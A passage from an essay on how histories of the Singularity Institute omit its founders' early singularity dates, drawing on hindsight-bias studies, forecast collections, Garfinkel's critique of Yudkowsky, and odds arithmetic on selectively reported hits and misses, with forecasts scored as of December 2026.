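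All of this concerned how startling an idea was. Yudkowsky had no failed dates to hide in January 2000, because none of his dates had arrived. The movement also discussed timing openly with beginners. The *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)* calls the date "the most asked question of Singularitarians" and says their answers range from the present to around 2030. The advice wasn't secret either. When Yudkowsky announced the plan on the Extropians list, he included a table of contents that named the section on introductory documents.

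He admitted in the plan that he had not yet rewritten his own websites to follow the advice, and there is no evidence that anyone used it when writing a history of the institute years later. The 2005 Wikipedia article explains seed AI, one of his more startling ideas, and is vague about the date, which is the opposite of what he recommended.

He wanted readers who later learned the whole story not to feel that the introduction had been a lie. Some later histories would fail that test. A reader told that the institute's mission in 2000 was to "help humanity prepare" could well feel misled on discovering a plan to build the first superhuman mind by 2010.

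### Ordinary forgetting

People also misremember forecasts without websites or summaries. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that left out how the war ended. He asked one group how likely each of four possible endings was. He told each of four other groups that a different ending had happened, then asked how likely each of the four had been, based on the account. People who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. Those told the British had won gave it 57%.

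In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending, and in a third he asked them to guess what uninformed people would say. In both experiments, the ending they had read still influenced their answers. The participants had made no forecasts of their own, so the result applies to people who read about the past as well as to people who remember it.

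Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth tested memory directly in *I Knew It Would Happen*, also from 1975. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked Israeli students how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao Zedong. Afterwards they asked the same students to recall their answers. The students tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened, and to understate those they had given to events they believed had not. Of the students recalling answers from three to six months earlier, 84% showed this bias.

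Later research supports the finding but suggests that the effect is modest. In 2004, Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies and found an average shift of 0.39 standard deviations. In 2021, Jieying Chen and colleagues repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found the bias again. A 1991 review by Jay Christensen-Szalanski and Cynthia Willham found that the bias was weaker when people learned that something had not happened. It may therefore be weaker for the founders' failed forecasts, which were of an event that did not happen.

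The evidence suggests that hindsight bias did not affect Yudkowsky's memory of his own forecasts. The bias should have made him remember them as later or less confident than they were. But when he recalled his old range of 2005 to 2020, he added that his real guess had been about 2008 to 2015, the same years he had given on the Extropians list on 22 January 2002.

The exchange that led to that message shows how quickly people can lose track of a date. Rafal Smigrodzki, a member of the list, had referred to a singularity arriving "as predicted in 2006". Yudkowsky said he knew of only one person who had predicted this, Dan Clemmensen. Smigrodzki (2002), in *When Singularity?*, replied that he had thought the prediction was Yudkowsky's. He had searched the archives and found that in January 2001 Yudkowsky had put the event between 2008 and 2025. Half an hour later, Yudkowsky answered that he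 didn't recall the prediction but would take Smigrodzki's word for it.

Yudkowsky probably meant the range from January 2001, since he had already said whose date 2006 was. But he doesn't seem to have given that range either. He announced that month that he had moved his date from 2025 to 2008, and Smigrodzki seems to have read the two dates as the ends of a range. The range Yudkowsky gave the next day ended in 2020. So Smigrodzki misread the archive, and a year later Yudkowsky accepted a mistaken account of his own opinion.

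Clemmensen could have cleared up the first confusion at any time. He had reminded the list in July 2001, in *Re-introducing Dan Clemmensen* (Clemmensen, 2001), that in 1996 he predicted a singularity no later than 2006. Three days after Smigrodzki's message, he confirmed that the date was his and called it arbitrary, though "not completely ridiculous".

Hindsight bias can't have caused any of these mistakes, because in January 2002 nobody knew how the forecasts would turn out. People were simply confused about who had said what, and their mistakes did not make Yudkowsky look better. Smigrodzki attributed to Yudkowsky a more extreme forecast than he had made.

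The evidence for the still earlier forecast of 2035 is equally thin, because Fehlinger attributed it to Yudkowsky from memory. Yudkowsky mentioned the figure in his reply without disputing it, which is some support, but the 2002 exchange shows that he could let a mistake about his own dates pass.

### What the archives kept

Three days before the confusion over 2006, Clemmensen told another mailing list that his first paper on the subject was lost. Damien Broderick, who had written about Clemmensen's forecast in *The Spike*, replied the same day that he had a copy, and posted it. Readers can still consult Clemmensen (1996), in *Paths to the Singularity*, because Broderick had kept the file for nearly six years.

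Although the short accounts leave out the early expectations, much of the other evidence for them has survived in a similar way. Volunteers keep the mailing-list archives online, and Timelines suggests that readers use its chronology to find out how the institute's mission has changed. Yudkowsky's own essays of 2008 describe his early mistakes in detail. When someone doubts that the founders gave early dates or planned to build an AI, other people usually find the proof within the same discussion.

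The disavowals, the changes of address and the arrival of newcomers are all well documented, and readers' comments show that each has confused somebody. But it is conjecture that any of them, or hindsight bias, led a particular writer to leave out a date. Hindsight bias is well established in laboratory experiments, but the participants did not have to choose what to include in a history. There is no evidence that the advice given in 2000 guided later writers.

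These causes, except perhaps hindsight bias, also don't explain why the forecasts would be left out but the warnings kept. A simpler explanation fits better, though it is also conjecture. People usually look into the institute's past to understand its present work, which the warnings help explain and an old target date does not. A writer with this purpose could leave out the dates without being embarrassed by them, or even knowing about them.

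The 2005 Wikipedia article is harder to explain, because it left out the predicted dates before they had turned out to be wrong. Perhaps the institute had already become vaguer about timing in public, and the article repeated the institute's statements.

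## How the omission changes the record of foresight, 2007 to 2026

A reader who knows the founders' early warnings but not the dates they predicted for the singularity will think better of them as forecasters than a reader who knows both. How much better depends on the full record, and people have tried to score parts of it since at least 2007. Several of these people made the founders look better or worse than they were by leaving something out, sometimes only the second half of a date range.

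### One year for each forecaster

Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, published *The Maes-Garreau Point* on his blog, The Technium, in 2007. He built on an observation by Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, that some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. For a talk in 1993, Maes compared the years people had publicly predicted for this with the years they would turn seventy. Her colleague Rodney Brooks recalled that the years matched in every case. Maes didn't keep her data, so Kelly and a researcher collected a new list of singularity predictions, with the forecasters' birth dates.

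In half of the cases, the forecaster expected the singularity within their own lifetime, assuming everyone lives to 100. Kelly proposed a law that most favourable predictions about technology fall before the forecaster's death, which is much weaker than what Maes had noticed. A 30-year-old who expects to live to 100 can satisfy Kelly's law by naming almost any year in the next seventy.

The list also gave each person a single year. For Yudkowsky it gave 2005, the early end of his range, and the reader who later doubted that he had predicted 2005 got the claim from this list. For Bostrom it gave 2004, probably taken from his paper on superintelligence, which gives that year as the earliest date at which a supercomputer might match a low estimate of the brain's processing power. An online critic objected that Bostrom spread his probability over the whole century and beyond. Anyone who trusted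 the list in 2007 would have thought that both predictions had already failed, even though Yudkowsky's range ran to 2020.

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a much larger collection. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year so that he could compare them, using the midpoint, rounded down, when a forecaster gave a range.

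Judging a forecast by the midpoint of its range is fairer than judging it by the earliest date, but it still counts some forecasts as failed before their ranges end. The midpoint is 2012 for the institute's range of 2005 to 2020, and 2017 for Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030. Vinge's forecast would have counted as wrong from 2018 onwards, with twelve years of its range left.

The dates in the collection often differed by fifty years. The most common forecast was 16 to 25 years ahead, which accounted for 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 others (39%). Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise brought no visible advantage. They found this unsurprising, because people get good at forecasting when they quickly find out how wrong they were, and AI forecasters almost never do.

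They also tested Maes's idea on 55 predictions. Only 12 (22%) put AI's arrival within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so forecasters don't usually predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them. The test didn't address Kelly's weaker law. Yudkowsky was 22 in 2001 and expected the singularity by the time he was about 30, so his prediction doesn't fit Maes's idea either.

The founders' dates from the 1990s look quite ordinary beside this collection. The midpoint of Vinge's range was 24 years away when he gave it, and Yudkowsky's 2021 was 25 years away. But the midpoint of the institute's range in 2001 was only 11 years away, which was a bold forecast, and not everyone at the time was as hopeful. AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* disputes the common view that past AI forecasts were unreasonably optimistic. It finds that, apart from a handful of very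 early ones, they look fairly similar over time.

In a follow-up study, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) asked volunteers to check Kurzweil's predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The predictions did surprisingly well, but Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate, which is a reason to be careful about who does the scoring. Most short histories of the institute come from the institute itself or draw on what it has published, so they have a similar weakness.

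### The teenager who had no curves

In the imaginary conversation he published in 2021, Yudkowsky defended the "teenaged futurist" who had forecast a seed AI's breakthrough for 2020. One character complains that the futurist didn't even put a probability distribution on his forecast. The character who stands for Yudkowsky replies that this is unfair, because in 1999 "almost nobody is putting probability distributions on things". He jokes that he hadn't yet told people to.

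That may be true of most futurists, but not of Yudkowsky. In the plan he announced on 1 January 2000, he gave a 95% range, a 65% range and an even-odds year for the arrival of nanotechnology. He also wrote that people should express beliefs "in curves and probabilities, not scalars and certainties". The surviving text dates from April 2001, so he could have added these passages after the announcement. Even if he did, he was stating forecasts as probabilities by April 2001, and he says that in 2002 he had still not been sent a standard book on judgment under uncertainty.

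Yudkowsky was giving ranges even in 1999. On 5 January, in *Major Technologies*, he told the Extropians list that he expected everything to be settled by 2025, with 2005 as the earliest year and 2040 as the latest (Yudkowsky 1999). This isn't a full distribution, because he attached no probabilities to the three years, and either the singularity or the end of humanity would have settled things. But it is much more careful than the single year he remembered in 2021.

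Yudkowsky's mistake denies his younger self credit for a good habit he had, so it isn't simply flattering. But it also works as an excuse, because nobody can blame a forecaster for misusing a tool he didn't yet have, when in fact Yudkowsky had the tool and drew the curve in the wrong place.

He also argued that the young man's one great virtue was making his forecasts plainly enough to notice when they failed. If the young man had protected himself with a wide, respectable-looking range around the same badly chosen year, he might never have learned anything. Vinge had wanted fixed dates for the same reason. This is a good argument for giving dates, but people can learn from a forecast only if they remember it, and few of the institute's later supporters ever heard of this one.

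### Garfinkel and the defence

Garfinkel wrote *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* because he thought some newcomers were more frightened than they needed to be. He concluded only that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates of the danger no more weight than those of any other intelligent person who has thought about AI risk for a long time. He offered six examples of poor judgment but treated only two as predictions that had clearly failed: the fear that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and cause extinction, and the institute's expectation of a superhuman AI by 2020.

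Three more examples concern arguments that he thought Yudkowsky had trusted too much. In the 2008 debate with Hanson, for instance, Yudkowsky suggested that once an AI had nanotechnology, economic output might plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Nobody can yet call that prediction wrong, because no such AI exists. The sixth example is that Yudkowsky seemed never to have taken the other five into account.

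The defender who compared this to criticising someone's school essays had a point about the nanotechnology forecast, which Yudkowsky last revised at about 20. Garfinkel had anticipated the objection and admitted that the example might be unfair. But he thought that 20 was not all that young, and that Yudkowsky had by then spent years on the subject among people who took it seriously. The old belief also closely resembled the new one, since in both cases Yudkowsky confidently expected an emerging technology to kill everyone soon. That resemblance justifies bringing up the forecast better than any argument about his age does. The objection is weaker still for the AI forecast, because the institute, a charity, published it and gave donors the date.

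Another argument was about whether Yudkowsky's disavowals should count. One commenter wrote that a person can disown an opinion but can't erase a bad prediction from their record. The defender answered that a forecaster who visibly learns from a mistake deserves more trust than one who would make it again. Both can be right, because the bad prediction stays on the record, but how it bears on the next forecast depends on what the forecaster learned. Garfinkel found that Yudkowsky's writing about his early errors mostly explains why he took so long to see that AI was dangerous. The autobiographical essays of 2008 support this finding, since they are good evidence that he corrected his philosophy but much weaker evidence that he corrected his forecasting.

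The defender also noted that Garfinkel had not quoted the institute's two qualifications, that its range was "only a guess" and that it depended heavily on funding. The defender thought the whole passage sounded more like a 70% range than a 90% one. It does when read alone, but in October 2001 Yudkowsky gave the same years a 90% probability. The five extra years he allowed for a lack of organised effort have also passed, so the forecast fails even with both qualifications.

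The defender's remaining complaint was about selection: anyone could write a similarly damaging post about any leading figure in effective altruism. Garfinkel had openly called his examples "cherry-picked" in a heading, and he wrote that a fuller survey would surely make a better impression. Arithmetic can help us judge how much such a list can show.

### The price of one bad forecast

Yudkowsky's October 2001 forecast is easy to score because he gave probabilities and 2020 has passed. His messages that month imply about a 5% chance of a singularity before 2005, 90% from 2005 to 2020, and 5% after 2020 or never. No singularity had occurred by the end of 2020, an outcome to which he had given about 5%.

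Suppose somebody else had given 50% to what actually happened, ten times the probability this forecast gave it. A reader who began by trusting both forecasts equally should now think the rival's is ten times as likely to be the better guide. One such rival was Spike Jones, who thought in the same discussion that the singularity was about fifty years away.

The ratio depends somewhat on the assumptions. If Yudkowsky meant to put all of the remaining 10% of his probability after 2020, he loses by only 5 to 1. Against a rival who gave 20% to a singularity after 2020, he loses by 4 to 1. Even a rival who was certain it would come after 2020 would beat him by no more than 20 to 1.

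This is a heavy loss for one forecast, but a well-calibrated forecaster will also be surprised this badly one time in twenty. To say something about the forecaster, a reader needs more cases, and the plan supplies another. His 95% range for nanotechnology implies a chance of about 2.5% that it would arrive after 2020. Multiplying the two figures gives

0.05 × 0.025 = 0.00125,

or one chance in 800 that both technologies would be late. A rival who gave even odds to each would have put it at one in four. On this calculation, Yudkowsky loses by 200 to 1.

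But multiplying is correct only if the forecasts are independent, and these weren't. Both rested on the belief that technology was moving very fast, so if one was late, the other probably would be too. In the extreme case, where late nanotechnology guarantees late AI, his forecasts put the chance of both misses at 2.5% and the rival's put it at 50%, a loss of 20 to 1. So the second miss makes his record between twice and twenty times as bad, depending on how far the two misses were the same mistake.

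### Three hits out of ten

Suppose a reader wants to know whether a forecaster is good (right 60% of the time) or poor (right 20% of the time). The forecaster has made ten independent forecasts, and three came true. A historian tells the reader about those three and nothing else.

Three correct forecasts look like very strong evidence of foresight to a reader who takes them for the whole record. If a good forecaster is three times as likely as a poor one to get any single forecast right, three correct forecasts in a row favour the good one by 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1.

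A reader who knows that the historian picked three hits from ten forecasts can conclude only that at least three of the ten were correct. A good forecaster will get at least three right 98.8% of the time, and a poor one 32.2% of the time, so the odds that the forecaster is good shrink to about 3 to 1.

Including the seven misses reverses the odds. A poor forecaster is twice as likely as a good one to get any single forecast wrong, so seven misses favour the poor forecaster by 2⁷, or 128 to 1. The hits favour the good forecaster by only 27 to 1, so the full record favours the poor one by almost 5 to 1.

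The same arithmetic applies to a critic who picks out three of the misses.

| What the reader learns | What the evidence favours |
|---|---|
| Three hits, taken for the whole record | Good forecaster, 27 to 1 |
| Three hits, known to be picked from ten forecasts | Good forecaster, 3 to 1 |
| Three misses, taken for the whole record | Poor forecaster, 8 to 1 |
| Three misses, known to be picked from ten forecasts | Poor forecaster, 1.2 to 1 |
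| All ten results | Poor forecaster, 5 to 1 |

On these figures, Garfinkel's critic was nearly right. Misses that someone has openly picked from a longer record are almost no evidence by themselves, because good forecasters have misses too. They are much more informative to a reader who has mistaken a list of hits for the whole record. When that reader sees three misses from the same ten forecasts, they mainly learn that someone had selected the hits, and the odds in favour of the good forecaster drop from 27:1 to about 2.5:1. Many people in 2022 knew Yudkowsky only as someone who had been right early, so it was useful for Garfinkel to show them the misses.

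The critics also leave things out. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), the catalogue on the Boys Who Cried AI website, labels each forecast either "Closed (falsified)" or "Open". It has no label for a forecast that came true, so however long it grows, it can't show that people who forecast AI are usually wrong.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, keeps the kind of record that would settle such arguments. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the coming year, which the next edition grades. Of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, the report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits. A list of only the hits or only the misses would be accurate but would leave out much of the record.

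Nobody has a list like that for the institute's founders. They never said which of their remarks were forecasts, so there is no agreed total to select from. The calculation with ten forecasts can show how strongly selection affects a reader's opinion, but it can't measure how well the founders forecast.

It also exaggerates the evidence on both sides by treating each forecast as a separate test. The founders predicted that machines would surpass people, that this would matter more than anything else, and that it could be dangerous. These are nearly one prediction, because the other two are much more likely if the first is right. If they are all right or all wrong together, three hits favour a good forecaster by only 3 to 1, even if the record is complete. A single success rate also hides how hard each forecast was, since predicting that AI will arrive eventually is far easier than predicting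 the year.

Yudkowsky's email of January 1999 has material for a list of successful predictions or a list of failed ones. He thought the next big technology would be collaborative filtering, in which a computer recommends things to a person based on what similar people liked, and he expected it to put substantial stress on "the social fabric". A sympathetic writer could quote this today as a prophecy about social media, while a hostile one could quote the next few lines. Yudkowsky expected most governments to ban "neurohacking", his word for altering people's brains to improve them, amid religious riots. He saw a substantial chance that technical people would secede from the United States or that mobs would destroy major scientific centres. He also expected someone to use nanotechnology to reduce the Earth to "grey goo". In the same email he wrote that everything should be over by 2025, a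 date that has held up much better than his other predictions.

### The dates in December 2026

In 2010, Vinge described the singularity as the arrival of creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". As of December 2026, nobody has built one, but machines are much closer than they were when Garfinkel and his critics were arguing. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 2% before OpenAI's o3 model raised it to 24%, and 40.7% when the review scored the 2025 forecasts. By September 2026 it was 94% (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

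The table shows how the main early dates stand. All are for the singularity or superhuman AI, except Kurzweil's, which is for human-level AI.

| Forecast | Years given | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Clemmensen, 1996 | By 2006 | Failed |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | 2021, or 2025 if he meant hardware parity | Passed |
| Bostrom, 1998 | By about 2033 | Open |
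| Yudkowsky, January 1999 | 2025, at the earliest 2005 and at the latest 2040 | Main date passed, range open |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2029 | Open |
| Yudkowsky and the institute, 2001 | 2005 to 2020, most likely 2008 to 2010 | Failed |

Most of the dates from the 1990s now look far better than those from 2001. Yudkowsky's email of January 1999 gave 2025 as its main date, while his 2001 curve peaked at 2008. If a singularity came in 2029, the first date would be four years too early and the second about twenty.

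A history that leaves out all the dates therefore hides some near-hits along with the misses. In 2015 all of these forecasts might have looked embarrassing, either because they had already failed or because the dates still ahead seemed much too early. Some would now reflect well on the founders, yet the history page on MIRI's website in 2025 mentions none of them.

The 1990s dates may also have done better because they were based on faster hardware. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by grind, which comes fairly predictably from work and money, from progress by insight, which nobody knows how to schedule. Forecasts based on hardware treat AI as grind. Armstrong and Sotala warned that such forecasts are valid only if AI needs no new insights, and forecasters seldom showed this. AI did need some new ideas, but much of the progress came from more computing power. Yudkowsky's date of 2008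 rested mainly on an insight he believed he had already had, and the resulting design didn't work out.

But the near-hits deserve only limited credit. Vinge and Yudkowsky put the singularity about 25 years away, much as other forecasters had done since the 1950s. Those who did so in the 1960s were wrong by decades. If somebody in every decade says "about 25 years", somebody will eventually be right, and the forecasts from the 1990s may have been close by chance.

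They might still turn out to be wrong. Vinge's range has only four years left. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) offers one way to judge his chances. Lifland and Kokotajlo had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over all coding and then become superintelligent during 2027. In February 2026 they found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they revised to about 75% in July. At the slower pace, the same change would happen between late 2027 and the middle of 2029, just inside Vinge's range. But leaving aside any help that AI gives to its own development, they expected the change to come later, because growth in computing power and research staff would slow.

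Forecasts made in the past two years have tended to underestimate progress, whereas the institute's overestimated it. Todd scored 18 months of these forecasts and found that most people had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best record on world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, and only company leaders were too optimistic, by a small margin. Todd was more optimistic than most, but in March 2025 he suggested that AI systems would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and they passed that score about a year early.

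Epoch AI's survey of forecasts for 2025 gives a less dramatic picture. The median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath and fairly close on most other tests. The clear exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where forecasts were 20 percentage points too low. So the experience of 2025 and 2026 doesn't prove that forecasters always underestimate AI, nor does the institute's experience prove that they always overestimate it. Someone who had read only the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions, whose oldest entries are all of people who expected too much too soon, might have learned to discount every early date, which would have been a mistake in 2025.

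### When, how and how dangerous

The founders made claims about when superhuman AI would arrive, how people would build it and what it might do to humanity. If a history keeps only the warnings, readers are likely to assume that people who warned of the danger so early were also right about timing and method. The founders' record on timing is mixed, with one bad failure in 2001, and their record on method is poor, since they expected a few programmers to write a mind by hand.

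Yudkowsky has partly conceded the point about method. In the 2021 conversation, he wished he had remembered, when he argued with Hanson, how far AI designs might improve without being specially adjusted for each field. He admitted that AlphaGo and the early GPT models had surprised him. He presents this as not having taken his own position far enough, because general methods worked even better than he had claimed. That is partly fair, but those methods also used more data and computing power than his plan allowed for, and Garfinkel counts this against him.

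The warnings about danger are much harder to score. If an AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to record that the forecast was right, so every extinction forecast that anyone scores will be a miss, as the one about nanotechnology was. This is unfair to the forecasters, but if they were exempt from scoring, they could never lose credibility over a failed forecast. The best available test is to check their claims about what will happen before the catastrophe, such as how suddenly AI will improve and whether its developers will be able to correct it.

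Garfinkel and the defender disagreed about what one of these tests would show. Garfinkel thought that the early arguments for danger had relied on an extremely sudden jump to superhuman ability, and that many researchers had since stopped expecting one. The defender replied that the danger hardly depends on whether the jump takes a week or four years. If that is right, the founders could be badly wrong about speed without weakening their case much. But four years would give people chances to notice trouble and stop that one week would not.

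How the founders phrased their warnings also affects how much credit they should get. Armstrong and colleagues judged Steve Omohundro's well-known paper on the drives of advanced AIs to be much better as a warning of what could happen than as a statement of what must happen. Vinge's and Yudkowsky's early warnings were also about what could happen, and such statements are very hard to get wrong. These warnings were valuable because few people were making them and because they gave others a reason to study the problem, but they are less impressive as predictions than a reader in 2026 might think.

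The failed dates should lower a reader's trust in some of the founders' judgments more than in others. The 2008 date depended on Yudkowsky's own design for a mind, so its failure does little to discredit Vinge's warnings. The nanotechnology forecast matters more because Yudkowsky was sure of a catastrophe that didn't happen, which is a good reason not to accept a high estimate of the danger merely because he gives it. Garfinkel took a similar view. He advised against special deference to Yudkowsky, but wrote in the same post that the risk from AI might plausibly deserve more attention than any other threat to humanity's existence.
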